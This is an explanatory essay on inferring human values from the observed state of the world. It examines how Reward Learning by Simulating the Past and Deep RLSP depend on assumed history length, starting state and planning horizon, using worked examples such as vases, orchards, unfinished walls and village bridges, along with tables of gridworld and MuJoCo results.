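# Choosing the time horizon over which an AI assumes humans shaped their world

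## Reading values from what people have made, and the time assumptions this needs

Value learning is a branch of AI research that tries to infer what people want from evidence, since nobody can write down in advance everything an AI system ought to respect. The evidence is usually behaviour, such as demonstrating a task or picking the better of two answers. A smaller line of work starts from things people have made and kept, such as tidy rooms, tools, buildings, laws and customs. These look the way they do partly because somebody cared how they turned out, so an AI can try to infer what those people cared about. To do this, it has to assume how long people have been at work on the thing, what they started from, and how far ahead they were looking. Different assumptions about time can lead it to infer quite different values from the same thing.

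The usual example, described in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019), is a household robot whose owner, Alice, sends it to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in its way. A robot whose only goal is to reach the door will walk straight through the vase. But Alice has been living in the room for some time, and the vase is still intact. In a companion post, *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019) infer that she probably wants it whole, because she would probably have broken it by now if she didn't care about it, and definitely would have if she wanted it broken.

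How much the robot can learn from an unbroken vase depends heavily on what Alice has been doing. If she moved in this morning, she has had no time to break anything, and the robot would find the vase whole however she felt about it. If she has lived there for ten years but never passes the corner where the vase stands, the robot learns almost nothing from those ten years, because she wouldn't have broken the vase in any case. Shah and Krasheninnikov concede that the robot learns little from finding a vase whole when it is far from Alice's likely routes.

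It also matters whether the thing would look different if people had not cared about it. Keeping a vase whole takes some effort, so most of the values Alice might have would not produce a whole vase. Dust settles without effort under nearly any values, so a dusty vase is no evidence that she likes dust. The carpet in Alice's room looks the same whether or not she has walked on it, so the robot learns almost nothing about her preferences for carpets. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) imagine a carpet that does show wear. If that carpet is pristine, people must have been walking around it.

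### From behaviour back to values

A reward function represents what someone values by giving a number to each state of the world, or to each action. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state, possibly with some randomness. Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a policy that collects a lot of reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function behind observed behaviour.

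In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) set out the problem and its main difficulty, which is that many reward functions fit any given behaviour. The extreme case is a reward of zero everywhere, since anything a person does is optimal if they value nothing.

The learner also needs an assumed rule for how a person's values produce their behaviour, which Skalse and Abate (2024) call a behavioural model in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The learner infers values by inverting this rule, so an error in the rule can become an error in the inferred values. Skalse and Abate call a mismatch between the assumed rule and the real one misspecification. They think some of it is unavoidable, because a complete account of how human preferences lead to human behaviour would settle many of the main questions in cognitive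 science and psychology. One way to get the rule wrong is to make a false assumption about time. A learner misspecifies Alice if it assumes she is looking an hour ahead when she is looking ten years ahead, just as it does if it assumes she never makes mistakes.

### Boltzmann rationality

Since people do stumble, most behavioural models allow for mistakes. The common choice is Boltzmann rationality, under which better actions are exponentially more likely:

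$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta v(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta v(a')}}$$

Here $v(a)$ is the value of action $a$ to the person, and $\beta$ measures how reliably they pick the better option. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random, and in the limit of large $\beta$ they always choose the best option.

Alice has $\beta = 1$ and wants to cross the room. She can walk straight through the vase or go around it, which loses her 1 point for the extra time. If she doesn't care about the vase, walking straight is better by 1 point, and she goes around with probability $1/(1+e)$, about 27%. If she loses 3 points when the vase breaks, going around is better by 2 points, and she does it about 88% of the time.

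If the robot finds the vase whole, how strongly this suggests that Alice cares depends on how many crossings the robot assumes have already happened. With no crossings, a whole vase is equally likely whether or not she cares, so it is no evidence either way. With one crossing, it is 3.3 times as likely if she cares as if she doesn't, which is decent but not strong evidence. With five, the vase survives with probability 53% if she cares and 0.14% if she doesn't, a ratio of nearly 380.

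The number of crossings the robot assumes also affects how much it thinks Alice cares about the vase. Over twenty crossings, even an Alice who values the vase at 3 points would have broken it with probability 92%. A robot that assumes twenty crossings and sees the vase intact will therefore infer that she values it at more than 3 points. If she made only two crossings, the robot will have overestimated how much she cares.

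Economists use the same formula but interpret it differently. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that in the economic version people always take their best option, and their choices look random only because an outside observer can't see all their reasons. On that reading, Alice had a reason each time she walked through the vase, perhaps that she was carrying a hot pan. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how developers commonly use the two-option case of the formula to train the reward models that score a chatbot's answers, using people's choices between pairs of answers. Those alternatives are shown on the screen, and history hardly matters. With a vase or a building, the learner must infer what else people could have done, and Jeon and colleagues warn that it may get this wrong.

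### Three assumptions about time

*History length*, $T$, is the number of time steps for which the learner assumes people have been acting on the world before it observes the world. The *starting state* is the state of the world the learner assumes they began from. The *planning horizon*, $H$, is how far ahead the learner assumes a person looked when choosing an action. These are easy to confuse, and an imaginary orchard helps to distinguish them.

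Suppose an AI finds forty mature apple trees in straight rows on a family's farm, and trees of this kind bear no fruit for their first seven years. If the AI begins by assuming that the family has worked the land for thirty years, started with a bare field, and plans about twenty years ahead, it can easily explain the orchard by concluding that the family wanted apples and was willing to wait for them.

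If the trees were planted early, lengthening the assumed history from thirty years to 150, with nothing else changed, strengthens the case that the family wants them kept, because the family has had about five times as many chances to cut them down and never has. It also weakens the case that they want *more* apples, because they have had five times as long to plant a second field and never did. An AI that believes the longer history should therefore be more hesitant both to cut down trees and to plant new ones.

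If we return to thirty years and change only the starting state, so that the trees were already standing when the family arrived, then nobody in the family dug forty holes. They only left the trees alone, which fits having no better use for the field as well as it fits a love of apples.

In the final case, the field is bare again and only the planning horizon changes, from twenty years to two. The trees bear no apples within two years of planting, so a taste for apples can't explain why the family planted them. The AI has to find a reward that came sooner, such as a planting grant or the pleasure of digging. It may well conclude that the family likes planting trees and is indifferent to fruit.

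Many models use a discount factor, $\gamma$, instead of a sharp cut-off like this. They multiply a reward's weight by $\gamma$, which is between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. At $\gamma = 0.9$ per year, fruit seven years away keeps 48% of its weight. At $\gamma = 0.5$ it keeps less than 1%, which is nearly the same as not looking that far ahead.

The planning horizon is part of the behavioural model because it is an assumption about what people were thinking. The other two assumptions, history length and starting state, are about past events, so an old map or a title deed could settle them.

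The literature doesn't always separate how long people have been acting from how far ahead they plan. Shah and colleagues turned the vase argument into an algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), which infers a reward function from one observed state by considering the past actions that could have led to it. They use the single symbol $T$ both for how long Alice has been acting and for her planning horizon. The two are equal in their model because Alice maximises her total reward over $T$ steps that end exactly when the robot arrives. She therefore looks $T$ steps ahead on her first move and hardly at all on her last. This assumption does little harm in a toy gridworld. On the farm, it would mean that whoever planted the trees planned for exactly the thirty years until the AI arrived, and that whoever pruned them this spring gave no thought to next year's crop.

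### Actions, single states and institutions

An AI has to assume the least about time when it can watch people act. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe is the largest published use of IRL, in which researchers at Google Maps inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. Each trip record includes the trip's start and length, so the starting state and the history length are known, but the AI must still guess how far ahead the traveller was thinking.

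With a single observed state, all three become assumptions. Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, point out that the learner then sees no actions and must jointly infer where a person came from and where they were going. In one task, a fire alarm interrupts someone spelling a word with six letter blocks, and the observer has to guess the word from the blocks left on the table. People are good at such inferences. Across several tasks, the judgements of 200 participants correlated strongly with those of a model that reasons backwards from the scene. The model assumes the snapshot is equally likely to fall at any point along the person's path, whereas RLSP places it at the end. This is also a time assumption, and it would greatly affect what a learner infers from an orchard planted three years ago.

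Untrained perception seems to have a short built-in history length. In a review of how people read objects for traces of others, Jara-Ettinger and Schachner (2024) note that people see a bitten cookie as bitten, not as flour and butter that somebody mixed and baked. Inferring the mixing and baking takes deliberate reasoning.

Even when an AI assumes the right length of history, one arrangement can have several motives. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (Fashae, Burke and colleagues, 2025) gives household robots four reasons why an object might be where it is: it fits the space, it is handy for frequent use, it belongs with related things, or people would expect to find it there. All four could explain cups next to a kettle. Frequent use is a plausible motive only if the owner has lived there long enough to form habits, but someone who moved in yesterday could still put the cups where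 people would expect them. The AI's guess about the length of history can therefore also affect which motive it infers.

Reading values from institutions requires the most assumptions about time. A law or a custom has many makers spread over generations, and each generation starts from what the last one left behind, so no single planning horizon covers them all. RLSP models only one person, Alice, and leaves modelling several people with different goals to future work. *Societal inferences from the physical world* (Tompkins, Jara-Ettinger and Schachner, 2025) argues that people intuitively infer a society's values from what it has built, and that from a monument left standing they may infer that the society endorses the views behind it, or at least tolerates them. But endorsing a view is as different from tolerating it as planting an orchard is from not cutting one down. Early accidents can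 also lock an institution in place because they become harder to reverse over time, a process known as path dependence.

Copying makes the problem worse because the number of people who keep a custom no longer shows how many chose it. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner report that people treat two identical designs as stronger evidence of copying when the design is inefficient, since two makers are unlikely to come up with the same bad idea separately. By the same reasoning, if forty villages share an awkward custom, one may have chosen it and the other thirty-nine copied it. A learner that treats these as forty separate decisions will be far too confident about what the villagers want.

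### What nobody made

All of this assumes that what the AI observes results from someone's action or restraint. Shah and colleagues give a case where that assumption fails. People want the atmosphere to contain oxygen, and it does, but people did not put it there. Shah and colleagues say the air suits us in spite of what people do, so RLSP would not infer that anyone wants the oxygen.

The air contains oxygen in every past the algorithm could simulate, whatever Alice values, so the ratio from the vase example stays at 1. A longer history helped with the vase, but it doesn't help here, because Alice could never have used up the oxygen and so never chose to leave it alone. Shah and colleagues think this hardly matters for household robots but may matter for more capable AI systems. That seems right, because a robot that tidies a flat will never be able to remove the oxygen. A system that could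 remove it would need to learn from some other source that people would mind.

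## How long people are assumed to have been acting

Whoever sets up RLSP has to choose the history length $T$ before the algorithm can learn anything from Alice's room. A wrong choice can affect its conclusions about different objects in different ways. If $T$ is too long, RLSP becomes too confident that Alice wants her vase whole, and it may also conclude that she has no interest in apples she picked herself.

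### From one observed state to a reward

RLSP describes a state by a short list of features, such as the number of broken vases or the number of apples in a basket. The reward of a state is a weighted sum of its features, $r(s) = \theta^{\top} f(s)$, where $f(s)$ holds the features and $\theta$ the weights, which RLSP has to find. Shah and colleagues wrote the features by hand and gave RLSP a complete model of how the room works, including that a broken vase stays broken.

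Given any guess at the weights, RLSP can work out how Alice would probably behave. It uses the Boltzmann rule, and it takes the value of an action to be the total reward Alice can expect from that moment until her $T$ steps run out. To get the probability of one complete past, it multiplies the probability of the starting state by the probability of each choice Alice made and of each result that followed. The robot sees only the final state, $s_0$, so RLSP adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that end there:

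$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{pasts ending in } s_0} p(s_{-T}) \prod_{t=-T}^{-1} \pi_t(a_t \mid s_t, \theta)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the probability that Alice chooses an action at step $t$, and $P$ is the probability that the action leads to the next state. Weights that explain the room well make this sum large. People may do something similar. Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger hypothesise in *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction* that observers understand someone they never saw by mentally reconstructing the events that left the physical evidence.

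In a made-up example, Alice either picks an apple, worth $\theta$ to her, or does something else, worth 0, at each step. She started with an empty basket, and the robot finds two apples in it. If $T = 3$, there are three possible pasts, because she could have skipped picking on the first, second or third step. If she picks with probability $p$ at each step, each past has probability $p^2(1-p)$, and their sum is $3p^2(1-p)$.

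If Alice has five possible moves at each step, she could have made nearly ten million different sequences of moves in ten steps, and for a hundred steps the number has seventy digits. RLSP avoids listing these sequences by using dynamic programming. It calculates how likely Alice is to be in each state after one step, uses those probabilities to calculate the ones for the next step, and repeats this until it reaches the present. This works as long as the room has few enough states to list.

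RLSP then improves its guess at the weights by gradient ascent, which means changing them a little at a time in whichever direction makes the observed state more probable. The gradient is an average over pasts:

$$\nabla_\theta \ln p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{pasts}} p(\text{past} \mid s_0, \theta)\, \nabla_\theta \ln p(\text{past} \mid \theta)$$

Each past counts in proportion to its probability, given the room as found and the current guess at Alice's weights. If each action has only one possible result, the gradient for a single past is the features that occur in it minus the features we would expect Alice to produce from the same start if she had the current weights. If chance affects the results, a further term corrects for it, because Alice didn't know how things would turn out when she acted.

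In the apple example, the gradient is the number of apples Alice picked minus the expected number, or $2 - Tp$, where $p$ is the probability that she picks at each step. Suppose RLSP starts from $\theta = 0$, so that picking and not picking are equally likely. With $T = 3$, the expected number is 1.5, which is less than 2, so RLSP raises $\theta$ to 0.69, where Alice picks two thirds of the time. With $T = 10$, the expected number is 5, so RLSP lowers $\theta$ to −1.39. The same two apples suggest that Alice likes picking if she has had three steps, but that she would rather do something else if she has had ten.

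### What to do with the reward

RLSP assumes that Alice was trying to get a high reward and ended up at $s_0$, so the reward it infers usually makes $s_0$ look about as good as a state can be. A robot that maximises this reward will often do nothing. Shah, in *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, calls this a "status quo bias" and argues that a single observed state is best suited to showing what a robot should leave alone. Shah and Krasheninnikov point out that if Alice's room is messy, the inferred reward won't favour cleaning it, even if she has just told the robot to clean.

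Shah and colleagues therefore add the inferred reward to whatever reward the robot's instructions specify:

$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \theta_{\text{Alice}} + \lambda\, \theta_{\text{spec}}$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much the instructions count. Using the instructions as RLSP's first guess about Alice's values worked about equally well, but the justification is odd. People mostly give a robot instructions when they want something to change, so the instructions should differ from what the room already shows. The researchers tuned $\lambda$ for every method they compared. A household robot would have no known correct answers to tune it against, so the test results probably make all the methods look somewhat better than they are.

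### Five gridworlds

The tests took place in small grids, each with a true reward and an instruction that left something out. The table compares RLSP with a robot that follows the instruction literally, a robot that avoids changing any feature of the room, and relative reachability, a method that penalises a robot for putting states out of reach. These results assume that RLSP is given Alice's starting state.

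| Method | Vase in the way | Toy train | Apples | Batteries, full instruction | Batteries, partial instruction | Far-away vase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | fails | fails | fails | succeeds | fails | fails |
| Avoid any change | succeeds | fails | fails | depends on penalty | fails | succeeds |
| Relative reachability | succeeds | succeeds | fails | depends on penalty | fails | succeeds |
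| RLSP | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

In the first room, RLSP correctly gives broken vases a negative weight. It also gives carpets a small positive weight, but only because the routes to Alice's door usually cross them.

The toy train runs around a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The robot that avoids all change breaks the train immediately, because a moving train keeps changing the room. RLSP gives no weight to the train's position, since the train would have moved regardless of what Alice wanted.

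In the apple room, the robot is given no instruction and has to infer that there is a task. The basket holds two apples, and it held none at the start. RLSP gives apples in the basket a positive weight and apples on trees a negative one, so the robot picks apples, which the other methods give it no reason to do.

The battery room has a train that stops after ten steps without a fresh battery. Alice started with two batteries, and now one is left and the train is running. The full instruction mentions the train, while the partial one mentions only the purple door. RLSP infers both that Alice wants the train to run and that she dislikes having batteries around, because the evidence barely distinguishes the two. The second inference is wrong, which is harmless in this room but would do more harm in a house with a drawer full of spare batteries.

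RLSP fails only on the far-away vase, which is on the robot's route but not on Alice's. RLSP gives the vase a weight near zero, so the robot walks through it. The two cruder methods protect the vase because they don't use Alice's past and discourage change in general.

### Getting the history length wrong

Shah and colleagues then varied the $T$ that RLSP assumed, without changing how long Alice had really been acting. The robot did worse when the assumed $T$ was too short. Someone who has taken only one or two actions could be pursuing almost any goal, so RLSP's estimate of what Alice wants stays uncertain.

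When the assumed horizon was too long, RLSP still correctly inferred what the robot shouldn't break, but its performance fell in the apple room, because someone who collected only two apples in a hundred steps can't have wanted them much. Its inference also went wrong in the battery room. The battery must have gone into the train two steps before the robot looked, so if $T = 100$, Alice must have waited until the 98th step to put it in, which hardly any reward function would make her do.

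A simple illustrative model, with invented rates, shows how strong these effects can get. If Alice is indifferent to the vase, she breaks it with probability 0.05 at each step. If she cares, the probability is 0.001. A keen picker collects an apple with probability 0.2 at each step, and an indifferent one with probability 0.02. The robot finds an intact vase and two apples, so the likelihood ratios are

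$$\text{vase: } \left(\frac{0.999}{0.95}\right)^{T} \qquad\qquad \text{apples: } \left(\frac{0.2}{0.02}\right)^{2}\left(\frac{0.8}{0.98}\right)^{T-2}$$

| Assumed $T$ | An intact vase favours | Two apples favour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | caring, by 1.65 to 1 | keenness, by about 20 to 1 |
| 25 | caring, by 3.5 to 1 | neither, to speak of |
| 50 | caring, by 12 to 1 | indifference, by about 170 to 1 |
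| 100 | caring, by about 153 to 1 | indifference, by about 4 million to 1 |

Lengthening the history adds only steps in which nothing happened. Each added step multiplies the evidence that Alice cares about the vase by 1.05, because someone who cares about a vase makes sure nothing happens to it. It also multiplies the evidence that she is keen on apples by 0.82, because someone keen on apples would probably have picked one.

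The figure of 4 million to 1 is so large partly because the model allows only two kinds of picker. If Alice can have any picking rate, the best estimate is $2/T$, which is one apple every five steps at $T = 10$ and one every fifty at $T = 100$. An error in $T$ therefore puts the estimate off by the same factor. For an intact vase, the best estimate of the breakage rate is zero whatever $T$ is, and a longer history only rules out more of the higher rates. An intact vase is reasonably compatible with any breakage rate up to about 26% per step after 10 steps, and up to about 3% after 100.

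Even if the robot only needs to learn what not to break, setting $T$ too high on purpose would make it protect many things that nobody wants. Suppose Alice has been there for 10 steps, but RLSP is run with $T = 100$. If she doesn't care about her vase, it will still be intact about 60% of the time, and RLSP will then give odds of 153 to 1 that she does care about it. Being too careful is a better mistake than breaking things, but it may annoy Alice when she asks the robot to clear the shelves.

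In the model, $T$ is also hard to separate from the assumed rates. An indifferent Alice with a 5% chance of breaking the vase at each step leaves it whole for 100 steps about 0.6% of the time. With half the chance and twice the steps, the answer is still about 0.6%. The result depends roughly on how many breakages an indifferent person would have caused by now. To calculate that, the robot needs to know how often careless people break vases as well as when Alice moved in.

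The steps may also not be independent. Perhaps half of all people settle on a route that misses the vase and then walk it every day out of habit. For them, a hundred safe crossings are no more informative than one. If RLSP allowed for this, the evidence at $T = 100$ would fall from 153 to 1 to less than 2 to 1, and a longer horizon would barely raise it. A learner that treats every day as a new decision will be badly overconfident about anything people do by habit.

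Raising $T$ adds no observations. It only changes what RLSP infers from the same room, and it makes those inferences depend more on RLSP's model of how the world works. If that model omits the fact that dust settles, RLSP may infer that Alice has been working to keep her vase dusty, and a larger $T$ will make that preference seem stronger. Recording thousands of people for a year and running ordinary IRL on the recordings would cost a great deal, while raising $T$ takes only more computing time. But the recordings would contain a year of actual actions, and an AI would probably learn more from them, even if they covered a much shorter period than $T$.

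Shah and colleagues found that a wrong $T$ did limited damage in their tests. At worst, the robot did about as well as it would have by only following its instructions. They warn that this may be specific to gridworlds, and there is good reason to think it is. A gridworld robot that wrongly infers that people don't care about apples just doesn't pick any, but a robot in a kitchen might throw out the ones in the basket to make room for something else.

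### Unfinished works

In RLSP, Alice plans only up to the moment the robot observes the environment, so the method works well enough for things she has finished. But people leave a lot of things half done, and RLSP has to treat these as what she wanted.

Suppose Alice is building a garden wall. The work takes ten steps, and she loses 1 point of effort at each. Once the wall is finished, she gains 5 points at every later step. The robot arrives after eight steps and finds the wall mostly built. If her plan ends there, she has lost 8 points and gained nothing, so wanting a finished wall can't explain what she did. If her plan runs for ten more steps, she will lose another 2 points finishing the wall and then gain 40 over the remaining eight steps, for a net gain of 30.

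RLSP assumes that Alice's plan ends when the robot arrives, so it has to explain her effort by something already present. How much harm this does depends on the features. If one feature counts rows of bricks, RLSP will give it a positive weight and the robot will keep building, which is fine until the wall reaches the height Alice intended. If another feature is scaffolding, RLSP may conclude that she likes scaffolding, and the robot will try to leave it up permanently.

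A larger $T$ doesn't help, because it moves the start of Alice's plan further into the past but leaves the end where it was. Letting her plan extend beyond the robot's arrival would fix this, and that requires a separate planning horizon or a discount factor. Shah and colleagues acknowledge a related risk that, because people make long plans out of smaller ones, a learner whose $T$ covers only part of a long plan might infer bad rewards. They don't know how serious this would be.

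Some things are unfinished because nobody has started on them. *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. You can't tell from the mess how clean he would like it to be.

People's future actions can be worth as much as their past ones. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a simple grid in which people have already moved the world close to the state they most want, and keep moving it closer if no AI interferes. With the paper's numbers, which it acknowledges are arbitrary, the future is worth about 7.8 points, of which about 4.1 come from how good the world already is and about 3.7 from the improvements people go on to make. RLSP's assumption about planning excludes the value of those later improvements, however large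 it is. A robot that preserves the present perfectly could therefore still leave people much worse off by getting in the way of what they were about to do.

### Where Alice started

In the tests in the table, RLSP was given Alice's starting state. A real robot usually wouldn't have this information, so Shah and colleagues repeated the tests with a uniform prior, which treats every possible starting state as equally likely before the robot looks at the room.

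Most inferences got weaker. RLSP gave broken vases a smaller negative weight in the first room, because it now included many pasts in which Alice started where she had no chance to break one. It gave apples in the basket a smaller positive weight, because one or both might have been there from the beginning. It ruled out starting with three or more apples, because the basket couldn't have lost any. The robot still behaved well in these rooms, and RLSP no longer made the mistake of giving carpets a positive weight, because Alice didn't cross them in many of the extra pasts.

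The robot no longer broke the far-away vase. If Alice might have started at the purple door, the intact vase is some evidence that she cares about it, because her shortest route from there to her own door would have gone through the vase.

In the earlier example, one crossing favours the hypothesis that Alice cares about the vase by roughly 3.3 to 1 if the robot knows that her route led past it. If the robot knows that her route didn't, the ratio is 1 to 1. If the robot doesn't know where she started, and one starting square in five would have put the vase in her way, the ratio is about 1.14 to 1 for both the near vase and the distant one. The robot then has much weaker evidence that she cares about the near vase, and slightly stronger evidence that she cares about the distant one. That slight increase may be enough to make the robot go round the distant vase if doing so takes almost no extra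 effort.

This improvement is slightly suspicious. Alice actually started in the far corner, so the robot protects the vase only because it gives weight to some histories that never happened. Shah and colleagues call the improvement counterintuitive and attribute it to RLSP no longer overfitting to a few pasts. A better defence may be that someone who lives in a room for years will set out from many different places, so a spread of starting points could be closer to the truth about a real Alice than the single journey in the test.

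Shah and colleagues conclude that the prior over starting states doesn't need much care. This probably doesn't hold outside small rooms, because the starting state and the history length have to be compatible. Marklund and colleagues use the game Minecraft, in which players build cities out of blocks, and distinguish the "primordial" state, before any human activity, from the "contemporary" state in which an AI arrives. If RLSP observed a Minecraft city of a million blocks, with a uniform prior and $T = 100$, and a player could place one block per step, the city could have gained at most a hundred blocks. Every possible starting state would then contain nearly the whole city. RLSP would learn that nobody had pulled the city down lately, but almost nothing about why anyone built it. To learn that, it would have to start from the empty landscape and use a $T$ long enough to cover all the building.

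A known starting state can also expose a wrong $T$. When Shah and colleagues gave RLSP the true starting state and a false history length, often no past of that length could connect the start to the present. They therefore used the uniform prior when they varied $T$, but this removed a check that would have caught many of the errors.

### Simulating the past backwards

RLSP has to list every possible state, and a real house has far too many. *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (Lindner and Shah, 2021) uses a house of cards to illustrate what a larger-scale version should be able to do. Someone who sees a house of cards will take care not to knock it over, even if they have never seen one before, because it clearly took effort to build.

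Lindner and colleagues built such a version, called Deep RLSP. It works backwards from the observed state to sample a few likely pasts, instead of adding up all possible ones. One neural network predicts which action Alice has just taken, and another predicts what state she was in before she took it. Deep RLSP repeats these two predictions until it has gone back $T$ steps.

Deep RLSP then simulates forwards from the state it has reached, with Alice acting as she would if the current guess at her reward were right. The gradient is the features in the backward run minus the features in the forward run. Suppose the current guess is that Alice likes breaking vases. The forward run contains a broken vase, while the backward run contains a whole one because it has to end in the room as the robot found it. Deep RLSP therefore lowers the reward for broken vases, and it stops changing the reward when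 the features of the two runs match.

Deep RLSP also learns its own features, from a collection of random movements that needn't involve people. The reward remains a weighted sum of these features. Lindner and colleagues expect that a neural network trained on one state to produce the whole reward would learn a useless one, such as 1 for that exact state and 0 for all others.

Deep RLSP starts training with a history length of $T = 1$ and adds a step whenever the gradient becomes small, or after ten updates at most, until it reaches $T = 10$. The team found this gradual lengthening crucial. Short histories are easier to match and give errors less time to build up.

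Using $T$ as a training schedule makes sense only if its exact value no longer matters much, and Lindner and colleagues say that it is "no longer critical". In RLSP, $T$ was the time between a particular starting state and the present. To keep this meaning, the team would have had to train the backward networks only on histories that began from plausible starting states and lasted exactly $T$ steps. Instead, they used a mixture of movements, so the networks learn what usually comes just before a given state, but not where or when Alice began. Simulating ten steps instead of five therefore shows a little more of the same past.

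This removes the need to choose $T$ carefully, but it also discards the evidence that made $T$ matter. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Alice walking out of San Francisco airport. If she started in New York, she must have taken a different flight than if she started in Tokyo, but Deep RLSP can't use that difference even when given where she lives. It also can't use the fact that a vase has survived for ten years, or that a basket has gained only two apples since last summer. The phrase "no longer critical" fairly describes the algorithm, but it isn't a finding that history length is irrelevant to what one should infer about people's values.

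Without a starting state, Deep RLSP could also conclude that nothing ever happened. If Alice stands still in an unchanging room in both the backward and forward runs, the runs match and the gradient is zero. Deep RLSP could then treat an orchard or a house of cards as having always been there, and infer that nobody wanted anything in particular. Lindner and colleagues recognise this possibility and say it didn't arise in their experiments. Giving more weight to backward runs that ended near a plausible starting state made little difference. These experiments may not be much of a test, because the simulated robots are constantly moving. A robot that sees a quiet room seems more likely to make this mistake.

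### How well Deep RLSP worked

Deep RLSP succeeded in the same gridworlds as RLSP when its features were supplied by hand. The harder tests used MuJoCo, a physics simulator, where the "person" is a simulated robot that has already learned to balance a pole, run or hop. Deep RLSP is given one or more snapshots of the robot and has to infer what it was trying to do. The snapshots include speeds as well as positions, so they give a little information about the immediate past.

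The table gives average scores over three runs with ten snapshots. "Average features" is a simpler method that leaves out the past and rewards a robot for being in states like those in the snapshots. GAIL, an established imitation method, also uses the expert's actions.

| Task | Expert | Deep RLSP | Average features | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole | 1,000 | 335 | 3 | 1,000 |
| Cheetah runs forwards | 13,236 | 6,917 | 6,245 | −296 |
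| Cheetah runs backwards | 13,361 | 7,917 | 12,829 | −283 |
| Hopper, a fall ends the run | 3,274 | 47 | 159 | 813 |
| Hopper, a fall costs points | 3,363 | 2,998 | 3,103 | 784 |

Deep RLSP got a little over half the expert's score at running, which is impressive given that it had ten snapshots and no reward function. The pole result is less reliable than it looks, because a score of 335 with a standard error of 333 is what one perfect run and two failures would give. The hopper learned to hop but kept falling over, so its score depends heavily on how falls are handled in the test.

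The simple method's results cast doubt on the idea that simulating the past was what helped. The method assumes no history, yet it beat Deep RLSP clearly at running backwards and slightly at hopping. Lindner and colleagues suggest that a single snapshot already specifies running very well. If the snapshot shows a body in mid-stride and moving fast, the body is probably supposed to be moving fast.

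Simulation seems to have helped more when the skill was less obvious. The team took snapshots of a Cheetah balancing on its front leg and of one making big leaps. From a single snapshot, Deep RLSP learned to balance fairly well, though it sometimes fell on its back. It needed 50 snapshots to match the leaps. The simple method produced nothing like either skill. The team judged these results by watching videos, because there was no true score and their attempt to measure similarity automatically was inconclusive. When they fully optimised the rewards Deep RLSP had learned, the balancing Cheetah tended to fall or do forward flips. So the learned behaviour was better than the learned reward, which is discouraging if the aim is to learn what somebody values.

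The team also tried histories of up to 30 steps and got worse results than with 10. They think errors in the backward guesses accumulate, and the simulated pasts did look less realistic beyond ten steps. They suspect the short history is also why the balancing is unsteady over longer periods. Ten steps is about half a second of a Cheetah's running, so these experiments are not evidence about inferring values from ten years in a house, let alone a few centuries of law.

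### Later work

No direct extension of RLSP seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. Most research on tidying robots doesn't simulate the past. In *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025) had 72 people arrange household objects in pantries, fridges and other storage places, then tested how well robots could put new objects where each person would want them. The robot sees how the person arranged things before, what is on the shelves now, or both. Methods that used both did better than those that used only one. Their own method, which uses a language model to summarise each person's habits, came closest to reproducing people's real arrangements.

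None of this needs a value for $T$, because the person has just put the objects on the shelf. The robot doesn't have to decide whether Alice chose the jam's position or never got round to moving it. It would have to decide in a house where some objects haven't moved since the previous owner left, and a list of past arrangements would help only if it went back far enough to show who put them there. Seeing the same room on several dates is still an advantage over RLSP's single look, because it lets a robot observe some of the history that RLSP must assume.

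*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that people act equally well throughout. RLSP's Alice knows from her first step how her room works, and she is no better at getting what she wants at step 100 than at step 1. In the 2026 paper, the person is still learning how to act well while an observer tries to infer what they want. The paper considers people whose choices gradually approach the Boltzmann rule, and people who are "no-regret", meaning that over time they do about as well on average as the best fixed strategy would have done. It proves guarantees for some ways of inferring preferences and shows that no guarantee is possible for others.

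The observer in that work watches every action, so the results don't carry over directly to a single observed room. But the problem gets worse for RLSP as $T$ grows, because a longer history is likely to include more of the time when people didn't yet know what they were doing. Alice may have put the vase by the door in her first week, before she knew how often she would carry shopping past it. If she has left it there since, RLSP would treat her original decision as if she had understood the room perfectly when she made it.

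## How far ahead people are assumed to have planned

In RLSP, Alice always plans exactly up to the moment the robot arrives, but real people plan anywhere from a few minutes to a few generations ahead.

Suppose a village needs a bridge. Stone costs 100 more than timber, and its durability is worth $v$ a year to the builder, because a stone bridge seldom closes for repairs. A builder who looks $H$ years ahead and counts each year equally will choose stone if

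$$vH > 100$$

An AI that finds a stone bridge and assumes $H = 5$ can infer that $v$ is above 20. If it assumes $H = 50$, it can infer only that $v$ is above 2. If the bridge is timber, it can infer that $v$ is below 20 when $H = 5$ and below 2 when $H = 50$. So a longer assumed horizon makes a stone bridge weaker evidence that people care about durability and a timber bridge stronger evidence that they don't.

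Suppose the villagers value durability at 10 a year, but an official who looks only five years ahead makes the decision. Five years of durability are worth 50, so the official chooses timber. An AI that assumes a 50-year horizon will conclude that the villagers value durability at less than 2 a year, which is less than a fifth of the true value.

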